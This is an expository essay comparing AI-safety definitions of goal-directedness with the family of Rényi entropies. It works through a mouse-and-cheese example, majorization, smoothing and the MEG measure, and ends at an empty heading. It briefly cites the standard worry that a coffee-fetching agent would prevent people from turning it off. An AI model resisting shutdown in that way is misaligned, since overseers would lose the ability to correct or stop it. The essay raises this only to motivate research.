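# Whether the many definitions of goal-directedness are like the many entropies

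## The argument from entropy to goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about some outcome. People ascribe it to one another, to animals and increasingly to AI systems. AI safety researchers have tried to define it precisely enough to measure, and have produced several definitions that rest on different kinds of evidence and sometimes differ on which systems have goals. Entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty, also has several definitions, which information theorists use side by side without anyone thinking the field is confused. Perhaps having several definitions of goal-directedness is just as harmless.

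### Entropy

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A fair coin has 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. A bent coin might have 0.8 and 0.2. In 1948 the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon showed how to turn any such distribution into a single number that measures how uncertain the outcome is.

The building block is surprise. An outcome of probability p has a surprise of −log p, so a certain outcome has none and a rare one has a lot, and the surprises of independent events add up. Shannon entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

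H = −Σ p log p

With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits. Each face of the fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. On the bent coin, heads has a surprise of 0.32 bits and tails 2.32, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. Shannon proved that this average is also a limit on compression. The best lossless code for a long record of the bent coin's tosses uses about 0.72 bits per toss on average.

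Other entropies summarise the same distribution differently. Min-entropy is minus the log of the most likely outcome's probability, which for the bent coin gives 0.32 bits. Cryptographers use it because an attacker with a single guess at a password will try the most likely one. Shannon entropy and min-entropy can even rank two distributions in opposite orders. A lottery with one outcome of probability 0.6 and four of probability 0.1 each has a Shannon entropy of about 1.77 bits and a min-entropy of about 0.74 bits, while a fair coin has 1 bit of each. Whether the lottery is more uncertain than the coin therefore depends on which entropy is used. Both measures belong to the family of Rényi entropies, which differ only in the value of one number.

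### A mouse and some cheese

Definitions of goal-directedness need more setup, and one example can introduce most of it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

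The mouse's policy is its probability of making each move in each situation. One mouse might go towards the cheese every time, another with probability 0.8. A trajectory is the record of a single run, for example that the cheese was on the left, the mouse went left, and it got the cheese. An observer with enough trajectories can estimate the policy. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the mouse prefers it, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With these values, the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an average utility of 0.6.

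A causal model contains variables (where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, whether it gets the cheese) and arrows showing which variables directly influence others. One can use the model to compute the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside. For example, an experimenter might put the cheese on the right by hand. More drastically, they might rig the grid so that the smell always comes from the side opposite the cheese, give the mouse time to learn, and see whether it changes its habits.

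Internal structure is how the mouse arrives at its moves. One mouse may have a fixed reflex to turn towards the smell. Another may imagine both moves, compare the results and pick the better one. In this grid the two mice have the same policy, so any measure that depends only on the policy gives them the same score, but a definition that requires a search over plans counts only the second as goal-directed.

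Entropy alone doesn't identify the goal. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 behaves at each choice like the bent coin, and its policy has a Shannon entropy of 0.72 bits. A mouse that goes left with probability 0.8 wherever the cheese is has a policy with the same entropy, because entropy measures how regular the movements are, regardless of their relation to the cheese. A definition needs something else to distinguish the two mice, and researchers disagree about what. MacDermott and colleagues add a utility function. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance one can predict the mouse's behaviour by assuming that it pursues that utility function.

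### Why people want a definition

Much of the demand for a definition comes from worries about AI. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discusses the standard worry that an AI agent told to fetch coffee may prevent people from turning it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. This prediction about a situation the agent has never met assumes that the agent has a goal and will do what best achieves it. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but admits to having no theoretical way to distinguish them. Some distinction is necessary because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else.

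Some of these researchers call their aim "deconfusion", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, adamShimi (2020) asked for deconfusion about goals and was open to different forms of it, which could be a mathematical formalisation, a breakdown into simpler parts, or even an accepted list of examples with different levels of goal-directedness. One practical reason was oversight, since somebody monitoring an AI system in training would like to check it for long-term plans, which manipulation probably requires.

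With Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, adamShimi then reviewed the literature and found five recurring expectations about goal-directedness. Goals should be a narrower class than all utility functions. Ascribing a goal to a system should help explain and predict what the system does. A goal-directed system should adapt when its circumstances change. It should take distant consequences into account, though almost all the writers who expect this work on AI safety. It should also pursue its goal efficiently, but it need not be able to reach it, just as a poor chess player can still want to win.

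Writers who share most of these expectations can still disagree about whether a thermostat is goal-directed. Those who judge by behaviour tend to say it is, because "it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts what it does well. Those who require an internal search over plans must exclude it, because it does no such search. Researchers are still looking for criteria, and *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store information about goals.

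### Dennett's intentional stance

The behavioural side of this dispute owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

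In chess, the intentional stance seldom predicts the exact move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and no further fact is needed to settle the question.

An obvious difficulty with Dennett's intentional strategy is that it seems to work even on furniture. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that the supposition adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same answer rules out a utility function constructed to assign 1 to whatever happened. But Dennett gives no formula for how much prediction must improve, or over what alternative,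 so people who want a numerical measure have to choose both themselves, and they choose differently.

Dennett denies that this makes goals a matter of taste. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Two ways of interpreting a person may even predict their behavior about equally well, and in that case both patterns are real.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, return to the mouse and ask whether it wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later, and whether it is simply trying to stave off hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

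Entropy has the same sort of dependence. A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits if the outcomes are its six faces, and 1 bit if the only outcomes are odd and even. This doesn't make entropy subjective, because there is one right answer once the outcomes are listed. A goal-directedness score can likewise be objective once the utility function is stated. But the questions about the cheese show that stating exactly what a mouse is after is harder than listing the faces of a die, and may be impossible.

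### The argument and what it needs

As a chain of premises, the comparison runs like this:

1. Entropy has many definitions that are not equivalent.
2. This is legitimate, and no sign that information theorists are confused.
3. Goal-directedness also has many definitions that are not equivalent.
4. So the number of definitions of goal-directedness is no sign of confusion either.

The argument in this form has no particular author. The closest published work is *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post about how to quantify the steering of the world towards preferred outcomes. It notes that information was a vague notion until Shannon gave it standardised measures on one scale, and aims for something similar for optimisation. One proposal it examines, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, so that getting the second best of eight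 scores −log(2/8), or 2 bits. The post finds that several ways of bringing utility functions into such a measure fail, because rescaling the utilities or adding an imaginary terrible outcome to the list changes the answer. The post is therefore looking for a good measure that nobody yet has, whereas the argument from entropy starts with many measures and claims that having so many is not a problem.

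Entropy shows that a concept can have many definitions without anyone being confused. To conclude that the many definitions of goal-directedness are legitimate too, one needs the further premise that they resemble the entropies in whatever makes the variety of entropies legitimate.

People who doubt that the field is confused have usually chosen a comparison other than entropy. *We are confused about agency*, a post whose title is a slogan it disputes, compares agency to biological life, which has a few shared principles, some hard physical limits and a great variety of mechanisms. It gives about a 65% chance that "confusion" is the wrong description. One commenter replied that people could have said the same of biology before Darwin. This is a serious objection, because naturalists then had many useful concepts but lacked the one that tied them together.

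Others think the variety itself causes trouble. *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses* uses "agency" as a central example of a word with several entangled meanings, and objects that general accounts of the danger from AI exploit the ambiguity. Suppose somebody shows that the mouse's moves are predictable from a liking for cheese, calls it goal-directed, and then infers that it will plan its way around a closed door. That follows only if the mouse searches over plans. The error comes from not saying which meaning of "goal-directed" is in use. Cryptographers specify which entropy they mean when they write "min-entropy", and researchers on goals could do the same without settling on one definition.

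Labeling the definitions of goal-directedness would not be enough to make them like the entropies, since one can label unrelated things. The Rényi entropies have more in common than labels. Three of their features could supply the missing premise, and each needs a separate test.

Every Rényi entropy takes only a probability distribution as input, so two people who prefer different entropies at least agree on what they are measuring. It seems doubtful that definitions of goal-directedness share an input in this way, because in the mouse example one researcher starts from a policy, another from a causal model and a third from the mechanism in the animal's head.

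The entropies also share a parameter, the order α. Varying it gives Shannon entropy, min-entropy, and the entropies between them. If the definitions of goal-directedness shared a parameter like this, a dispute over which definition to use would be a dispute over the parameter's value.

Another feature is the linking theorem, a proved relation between two measures, such as an inequality, an equality in a limit or a shared ordering. Min-entropy, for instance, is never larger than Shannon entropy, so a value for one constrains the other. Such theorems might exist even between definitions that take different inputs and share no parameter, so this feature is the most likely to hold if the others fail. One candidate came up in the dispute over *We are confused about agency*. A commenter held that any comprehensive theory of agents with limited resources should yield the theory of unlimited agents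 as the limits are relaxed. The author replied that this describes what a clean theory of limited agents would have to do, but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

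## How one parameter and the limit theorems link the Rényi entropies

The Rényi entropies all take a probability distribution as input, share one parameter and are linked by many theorems. Alfréd Rényi introduced them in 1961 while looking for the most general measure of information that still adds up over independent events. Boltzmann entropy and Kolmogorov complexity do not belong to the family, because their inputs are not probability distributions.

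### One formula, four familiar entropies

For a distribution P with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(P) = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

To compute the Rényi entropy of order α, one raises each probability to the power α, adds the results, takes the logarithm and divides by 1 − α. The order can be any positive number except 1, where the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Limits give the values at 0, 1 and infinity.

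As α goes to 0, p^α goes to 1 for every outcome with nonzero probability. The sum becomes the number of such outcomes, and the entropy becomes the logarithm of that number, which is the Hartley entropy.

As α goes to 1, both log Σ p^α and 1 − α go to 0, so the limit of their ratio is the ratio of their derivatives (l'Hôpital's rule). At α = 1, the derivative of log Σ p^α is Σ p log p and the derivative of 1 − α is −1, so the limit is −Σ p log p, which is Shannon entropy.

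Setting α = 2 in the formula gives −log Σ p² directly, without taking a limit. This is called the "collision entropy" because Σ p² is the probability that two independent draws give the same outcome.

For large α, the most likely outcome dominates the sum Σ p^α. If its probability is p_max and there are n outcomes, the sum lies between p_max^α and n times p_max^α, so its logarithm lies between α log p_max and α log p_max + log n. When we divide by 1 − α and let α grow, the log n term vanishes and the limit is −log p_max, the min-entropy.

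The table gives these four entropies in bits for a fair coin, the bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, and a lottery whose four outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Order | Name | Formula | Fair coin | Bent coin | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hartley entropy | log of the number of possible outcomes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | −Σ p log p | 1 | 0.722 | 1.357 |
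| 2 | Collision entropy | −log Σ p² | 1 | 0.556 | 0.943 |
| ∞ | Min-entropy | −log p_max | 1 | 0.322 | 0.515 |

The values in each column never increase from top to bottom. This follows from a classical theorem about averages, which the textbook *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) uses as groundwork for the whole family. The rarity of an outcome with probability p is 1/p, so the bent coin's heads has rarity 1.25 and its tails has rarity 5. The power mean of order t averages these two numbers by raising each to the power t, taking the ordinary weighted average, and then taking the t-th root. Order 1 gives the arithmetic mean, the limit at order 0 gives the geometric mean, order −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the limit at minus infinity gives the smallest number.

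The power mean of the rarities of order 1 − α, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is (Σ p · p^(α−1))^(1/(1−α)), which simplifies to (Σ p^α)^(1/(1−α)). Its logarithm is H_α. So every Rényi entropy is the logarithm of an average rarity, and the order determines the kind of average. For the bent coin, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 2, 1.65 and 1.47, and the minimum is 1.25. Their logarithms make up the bent coin's column in the table.

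A power mean strictly increases with t unless all the numbers are equal, in which case it is constant. Here t = 1 − α, which falls as α rises, so the Rényi entropy never rises with α. It stays constant only if all possible outcomes have the same rarity, that is, if the distribution is uniform. Every order then gives log n, as in the fair coin's column.

Because the Rényi entropies all agree on uniform distributions, they share one scale. An entropy of 3 bits, at any order, equals that of a fair choice among eight possibilities. Ecologists often undo the logarithm and report an "effective number" of species, called a Hill number. A forest with an effective number of eight at some order is as diverse, measured at that order, as a forest with eight equally common species.

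Knowing one entropy also limits what the others can be. Min-entropy is the smallest member of the family, and it bounds the entropies of order α > 1 from above. Because Σ p^α is at least p_max^α, H_α is at most α/(α − 1) times the min-entropy, so the collision entropy is at most twice the min-entropy. This factor grows without limit as α falls to 1, and the bound does not extend to Shannon entropy. For example, if one outcome has probability one half and 2²⁰ others (about a million) share the remaining half equally, the min-entropy is 1 bit and the Shannon entropy is 11 bits. With more outcomes, the gap can be arbitrarily large. If the number of outcomes has a known limit, the gap is also limited, and *Sharp Bounds on Arimoto's Conditional Rényi Entropies Between Two Distinct Orders* (2017) gives the tightest possible bounds on the entropy of one order when the entropy of another is known.

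### Where the orders disagree, and where they cannot

In the table, the lottery has higher entropy than the fair coin at orders below about 1.8 and lower entropy at orders above it. The lottery is easier to guess in one try, but a long series of its results takes more space to write down than an equally long series of coin flips.

On many other pairs of distributions, the orders cannot disagree because one distribution majorizes the other. Q majorizes P if, for every k, the k largest probabilities in Q add up to at least as much as the k largest in P, with zeros added to the shorter list if necessary. This means that a person allowed k guesses is at least as likely to guess correctly when the outcome is drawn from Q as when it is drawn from P.

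The lottery's running totals are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. For the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) they are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the lottery majorizes it. For the fair coin they are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The lottery's total is higher than the coin's after one guess and lower after two, so neither majorizes the other.

Random shuffling gives another reason to take majorization seriously. *The trumping relation and the structure of the bipartite entangled states* records that Q majorizes P exactly when a doubly stochastic matrix, a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1, turns Q into P. Applying such a matrix amounts to shuffling the labels of the outcomes at random. A random shuffle should not make anything more predictable, so a measure of uncertainty should not fall after one.

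None of the Rényi entropies is strange in this way. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (2018) states that if Q majorizes P, the entropy of Q is no larger than the entropy of P at any positive order. Jensen (2018), in *Asymptotic majorization of finite probability distributions*, adds that Q's entropy is strictly smaller at positive finite orders, unless P and Q are rearrangements of the same probabilities. A distribution with one guaranteed outcome majorizes every other, and every distribution majorizes the uniform one on the same outcomes, so all the orders give the first the lowest entropy and the uniform one the highest. The orders can disagree only about pairs in which neither distribution majorizes the other, such as the coin and the lottery.

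### What the whole family determines

Together, the Rényi entropies determine everything about a distribution except the names of its outcomes, although any single one discards most of it. Suppose somebody knows every Rényi entropy of the lottery but not the lottery itself. They get the largest probability, 0.7, from the min-entropy of 0.515 bits, and Σ p^α for every α from the other orders. Dividing this sum by 0.7^α gives a number that approaches 1 as α grows, so only one outcome has probability 0.7. They then subtract 0.7^α from the sum to remove that outcome and repeat the procedure on the remainder, finding three outcomes of probability 0.1, after which nothing is left.

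The argument uses only large values of α, so *Entropy and Diversity* requires only a set of orders with no upper limit. *On observability of Renyi's entropy* mentions an explicit inversion formula for the same purpose.

Immune cells, for example, are grouped into clones that share a receptor, and *Quantifying lymphocyte receptor diversity* (2016) treats the distribution of clone sizes as the most complete description of their diversity. The full range of Rényi entropies contains the same information, but a single index is often more useful because immunologists can compare it between patients or tissues. An immunologist who prefers order 2 and a colleague who prefers order 1 are studying the same distribution and choosing to report different parts of its description.

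### Catalysts

If Q majorizes P, then P has the higher entropy at every order. The converse is false. For example, A = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) has a higher Rényi entropy than B = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) at every order (1.72 bits against 1.5 for Shannon, 1.32 against 1 for min-entropy), but B does not majorize A, because the probabilities of B's two most likely outcomes add up to 0.75 and those of A's add up to 0.8.

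The comparison changes when an independent coin toss with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 is added to each distribution. The combined running totals for A begin 0.24, 0.48, 0.64, 0.80, 0.86, 0.92. For B they are 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90, 1. B with the coin majorizes A with the coin, although B alone does not majorize A alone. The coin acts as a catalyst because it makes the comparison possible and is the same on both sides. The review *Catalysis of entanglement and other quantum resources* (2022) recounts how Jonathan and Plenio discovered the effect in quantum physics in 1999. There, majorization determines whether two separated parties can convert one entangled state into another. A borrowed entangled state can make an otherwise impossible conversion possible and be returned unchanged.

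Two papers from 2007 established exactly when a catalyst exists. *Inequalities that Collectively Completely Characterize the Catalytic Majorization Relation* (Klimesh, 2007) gives one inequality for every real number r. For positive r, A's Rényi entropy of order r must be strictly higher than B's. These ordinary Rényi entropies are not quite enough, because there are also inequalities for r = 0, which compares the sums of the logarithms of the probabilities, and for all negative r, where the least likely outcomes dominate Σ p^r. In the example above, the extra conditions hold automatically because B has only three possible outcomes and A has four. They can matter when both distributions have the same number of possible outcomes.

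Turgut (2007), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Trumping Relation*, reached an equivalent result in terms of power means and Shannon entropy, and gave a full proof where Klimesh gave an outline. The proof constructs the catalyst. It first assumes that, apart from a common factor, all the probabilities in both distributions are whole-number powers of one number ω. The difference between the two sums Σ p^r is then a polynomial in the variable ω^r. This polynomial has one positive root because both lists of probabilities are equally long and another because both add up to 1, and the inequalities guarantee that it has no others. Turgut shows that dividing out those two roots leaves a ratio of two polynomials without negative coefficients, and that the coefficients of the denominator can be whole numbers. Each of these whole numbers is the number of outcomes the catalyst should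 have at a particular probability. An approximation then extends the result to other distributions.

Guillaume Aubrun and Ion Nechita had already found a simpler condition for cases where a small error is allowed. If it is enough to get arbitrarily close to A, then A's entropy need only be at least as high as B's at orders from 1 upwards. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (2023) gives a new proof. The lower orders don't matter because the approximation may contain extra outcomes. Adding many outcomes of tiny probability raises the Hartley entropy greatly while hardly changing the distribution, so a condition on Hartley entropy is easy to meet.

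### Large samples

Repetition can have the same effect as a catalyst. Jensen proved that if P's Rényi entropy is strictly higher than Q's at every order from 0 to infinity, then a long enough series of independent draws from Q majorizes an equally long series from P, even if one draw from Q does not majorize one draw from P. The strict inequality is also necessary at every positive finite order, but Jensen left open the exact requirement at orders 0 and infinity.

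In the quantum setting, you can convert P into any distribution that majorizes it. Jensen's main result gives the maximum number of copies of Q you can get per copy of P when converting many copies at once. This maximum is the smallest value of H_α(P)/H_α(Q) over all α.

Every entropy of the fair coin is 1 bit, and the lottery's largest entropy is its Hartley entropy of 2 bits, so a coin converts into half a lottery. In the other direction the lottery's smallest entropy sets the rate, and a lottery converts into 0.515 coins. A round trip therefore leaves only about a quarter of the coins. If the traders accept an error that vanishes as the quantities grow, Shannon entropy alone sets the rate, so the other orders matter only when the conversion must be exact. With that error allowed, a coin converts into 0.737 lotteries and a lottery into 1.357 coins, and a round trip loses nothing.

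The Rényi family also arises from general requirements, without starting from Rényi's formula. A divergence measures how different two distributions are. The Rényi divergence of P from Q is (1/(α − 1)) log Σ p^α q^(1−α), and if Q is uniform on n outcomes, it equals log n − H_α(P), the amount by which P's entropy falls short of the maximum. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, studied experiments that test which of two hypotheses is true. One experiment dominates another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if it is at least as useful for every decision that depends on the answer.

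Mu and colleagues give an example of two tests for deciding which of two hypotheses is true. The first settles the matter half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The second always gives an answer and is right 90% of the time. After one run, the second test is better for someone who just wants to guess correctly, with a 90% chance of success against 75%. After ten runs, the first is slightly ahead, 99.95% against 99.91%, and with enough runs it is better for every decision. Mu and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, one experiment dominates another in large samples exactly when all its Rényi divergences are higher, with the two hypotheses taken in either order.

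From this they derived, without assuming Rényi's formula, that every divergence meeting three requirements is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences, possibly of infinitely many orders. The divergence must be additive over independent experiments, never increase when somebody processes the data, and be finite whenever the likelihood ratios are bounded.

The theorem concerns pairs of distributions. *Classical and Quantum Information Measures Characterizing Convertibility* (Verhagen, 2026) extends the approach to groups of any number of distributions, including ones with different sets of possible outcomes. Additivity and the rule about processing again pick out the relevant measures. A further requirement, that the measure be the logarithm of something that adds up over separate groups of outcomes, narrows them to generalised Rényi divergences. In some settings, Verhagen also shows that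 if one removes an open range of this family, the remaining inequalities no longer guarantee that a conversion is possible. A theorem of this kind about goal-directedness would derive the acceptable measures from a few properties that any measure of it should have.

### Two limits that are easy to confuse

Shannon entropy is the limit of the Rényi entropies of a fixed distribution as α goes to 1. People also say that Shannon entropy is what matters "in the limit" of many repetitions. This is a separate fact, because here the measure stays fixed while the distribution changes from one toss of a coin to n tosses.

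The Rényi entropies are additive over independent events, so n tosses of a coin have exactly n times the entropy of one toss, at every order. Repetition by itself therefore does not bring the entropies per toss closer together. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has a min-entropy of 0.152 bits and a Shannon entropy of 0.469 bits, and after a million tosses both are unchanged per toss.

The average surprise per toss of the observed record does converge. The surprise of a series of tosses is the sum of the surprises of the single tosses, and by the law of large numbers the average of many independent quantities approaches their expected value, which here is the Shannon entropy H. So for any positive margin δ, the probability that a record of n tosses has a surprise between n(H − δ) and n(H + δ) goes to 1 as n grows. This is the asymptotic equipartition property.

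For a thousand tosses of the 0.9 coin, a record with exactly 100 tails has a surprise of 469 bits. The record with no tails has a surprise of only 152 bits. It is the most probable single record, and it alone determines the min-entropy. Yet it will almost certainly never occur, because it is only one record and astronomically many have about 100 tails. Hartley entropy errs in the other direction because it counts all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ records equally, including the ones that are nearly all tails, so it stays at 1 bit per toss.

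### Smoothing

The remedy is to ignore events whose total probability is very small. In *Simple and Tight Bounds for Information Reconciliation and Privacy Amplification*, Renner and Wolf define smoothed Rényi entropies by removing up to ε of probability from the distribution, so the remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1. They choose what to remove so that the entropy is as large as possible for orders above 1 and as small as possible for orders below 1.

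Smoothing is simple at the two ends of the Rényi family. The smoothed min-entropy is found by trimming the largest probabilities, and the smoothed Hartley entropy by deleting the least likely outcomes. With a budget of 0.1, trimming lowers the lottery's largest probability from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises its min-entropy from 0.515 to 0.737 bits. Deleting one of the outcomes of probability 0.1 instead leaves three outcomes and lowers the Hartley entropy from 2 bits to 1.585.

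Smoothing makes a modest difference for one lottery ticket but a large one for a long series of tosses. The records with far too few tails have a total probability close to zero, so even a tiny ε is enough to remove them all. The smoothed min-entropy of the 0.9 coin therefore rises from 0.152 towards 0.469 bits per toss, and the smoothed Hartley entropy falls from 1 towards the same 0.469. Renner and Wolf state that, for every order other than 1, the smoothed entropy per toss tends to Shannon's as n grows and then ε shrinks to zero. They remark that this is "not true at all" for the plain Rényi entropies. The limits must be taken in that order, because setting ε to zero first gives back the plain entropies and their constant rates.

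A limit theorem is of little use to somebody with a fixed number of tosses unless it comes with a rate. Holenstein and Renner (2006), in *On the Randomness of Independent Experiments*, supply one. For n independent draws from a set of m possible outcomes, and any δ, the smoothed min-entropy is at least n(H − δ) and the smoothed Hartley entropy at most n(H + δ), provided the budget is

ε = 2^(−nδ² / (2 log²(m + 3)))

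For 10,000 tosses of the 0.9 coin and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a budget of about 0.0016. With that budget, the min-entropy is at least 3,690 bits, compared with 1,520 without smoothing. For a fixed budget, δ is proportional to 1/√n, so making δ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tosses. Holenstein and Renner also give distributions for which the bound is close to the best possible.

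Smoothing simplifies the family even for a single draw. Renner and Wolf show that every smoothed entropy of order below 1 equals the smoothed Hartley entropy, and every one of order above 1 equals the smoothed min-entropy, up to a small change in the budget and an additive term that doesn't depend on the distribution. That term is log(1/ε′) divided by the distance of α from 1, where ε′ is the change in the budget, so it is small unless α is very near 1. Someone who can tolerate small errors therefore has only two entropies to choose between, and even those two agree after many independent repetitions.

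Smoothing also gives the other Rényi entropies an approximate chain rule. Shannon entropy obeys the chain rule exactly, meaning that the uncertainty about X and Y together is the uncertainty about Y plus the remaining uncertainty about X once Y is known. The plain entropies of order 0, 2 and infinity break this rule, which makes them awkward in long calculations. Their smoothed versions satisfy it as a set of inequalities with small error terms. Since only Shannon entropy obeys the rule exactly, the members of the family are not interchangeable in every respect.

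### How a task fixes the order

In a single draw, or when the draws depend on each other, the entropies can stay far apart even after smoothing. For example, suppose a faulty device outputs 1,000 random bits half the time and 1,000 zeros the other half. Its Hartley entropy is 1,000 bits, its Shannon entropy about 501 and its min-entropy about 1. With a smoothing parameter of 0.01, the Hartley entropy is still above 999 bits and the min-entropy is still about 1.

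Each of these numbers is the right one for a different task. An engineer who wants short messages on average can send a single bit when the device is stuck, and otherwise one bit followed by the full string. The average length is 501 bits, which is the Shannon entropy. An engineer who must reserve a fixed amount of memory, and can tolerate losing the string only once in a hundred times, needs practically the full 1,000 bits. A cryptographer can extract almost no secret key from the output, because an attacker who guesses "all zeros" is right half the time.

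Renner and Wolf prove that this match between tasks and entropies holds in general. The fixed number of bits needed to store an outcome and recover it except with probability ε is the smoothed Hartley entropy, up to a term that depends only on ε. The number of bits one can extract that are uniformly random except with probability ε is the smoothed min-entropy, up to a similar term. Renner and Wolf prove both upper and lower bounds, so no better method of compression or extraction could make another entropy the relevant one.

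The lower bound for extraction comes from the leftover hash lemma. If a source has κ bits of min-entropy, a randomly chosen hash function can extract τ bits whose distance from perfect randomness is at most 2^(−(κ−τ)/2). For example, 168 bits of min-entropy are enough to extract a 128-bit key that is within about one in a million of perfect randomness. Shannon entropy can't replace min-entropy in this condition, as the faulty device shows.

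With many independent draws, compression and extraction have the same answer, the Shannon entropy, which can give the impression that there is only one kind of uncertainty. Renner and Wolf were interested in quantum cryptography, where assuming independence is dangerous. Two people, Alice and Bob, exchange quantum particles to establish a secret key, and an eavesdropper, Eve, tampers with the particles on the way. Treating the particles as independent repetitions means assuming that Eve attacks each one separately and in the same way, which she has no reason to do.

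Without that assumption, the analysis needs both entropies. Suppose that after the exchange Alice holds X, Bob holds an imperfect copy Y, and Eve has learned Z. Alice sends Bob enough information to correct his copy, then both hash the result down to a key. If Alice has processed her data optimally beforehand, the longest secure key they can get through messages from Alice to Bob is, up to small terms, the smoothed min-entropy of X given Z minus the smoothed Hartley entropy of X given Y. The min-entropy measures Eve's uncertainty because the key must stay secure against her best guess, while the Hartley entropy is used for Bob because Alice's message must be long enough to single out the right value among nearly all those he still considers possible.

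## Definitions that score behaviour

Some definitions of goal-directedness judge a system only by its behaviour, so they are the most likely to share an input, as the entropies do. Two of them, MEG and a Bayesian test for distinguishing agents from devices, quantify Dennett's intentional stance, but they measure predictive success differently and compare it with different alternatives.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

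Measuring how well a liking for cheese predicts a mouse's moves requires knowing how a mouse that likes cheese would move. A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a skilful one, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of success. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest Shannon entropy. These policies make up the maximum entropy policy set. Choosing the most random policy excludes habits that the goal doesn't explain, such as a preference for turning left.

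For a single decision, the policies in the set have a simple form. The probability of move d in situation s is proportional to

exp(β × average utility of d in s)

where β, the rationality parameter, can be any number. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random. As β grows it chooses the better move more and more reliably, and with a negative β it favours the worse one.

MEG is the predictive success of the best policy in this set, minus the success of a random guess:

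MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | S) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy and π* ranges over the maximum entropy policy set. D is the move the mouse makes in situation S, n is the number of moves open to it, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

With utilities of +1 and −1 as before, the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 has a MEG of 0.19 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A policy in the set goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The policy that predicts this mouse best has β = log 2, which makes that probability 0.8. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip would give −0.69, and MEG is the difference. The mouse that always goes to the cheese can be predicted perfectly, so its MEG is 0.69 nats. The mouse that goes left with probability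 0.8, wherever the cheese is, has a MEG of 0 because no cheese-seeking policy predicts it better than a coin flip.

In a given environment, MEG for a known utility function depends on the policy only through its average utility, because log π*(D | S) equals β times the move's expected utility, minus a term that depends only on the situation. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, also succeeds with probability 0.8 overall. Its MEG is again 0.19, although its behaviour is less random.

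However, performance depends on ability as well as goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier measures, including MEG, which Everitt helped devise with MacDermott, fail to separate the two. The paper defines goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its capabilities towards a goal. Its score divides the system's performance above chance by the best performance above chance that its capabilities allow. A mouse that always follows its nose gets the full score of 1, even if its nose is right only 80% of the time. The mouse can also get the full MEG of 0.69, but only if the observer includes the unreliable nose in the model of the environment. If the observer models the mouse as able to see the cheese, its MEG is 0.19.

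The capability-based score therefore needs an extra input, which Everitt and colleagues estimated from separate tests. For example, they had language models estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, and then build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. Most of the models tested, which dated from early 2025 or earlier, did worse on the tower task than their measuring skills allowed, often because they took too few measurements.

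### Scale, bounds and nearby goals

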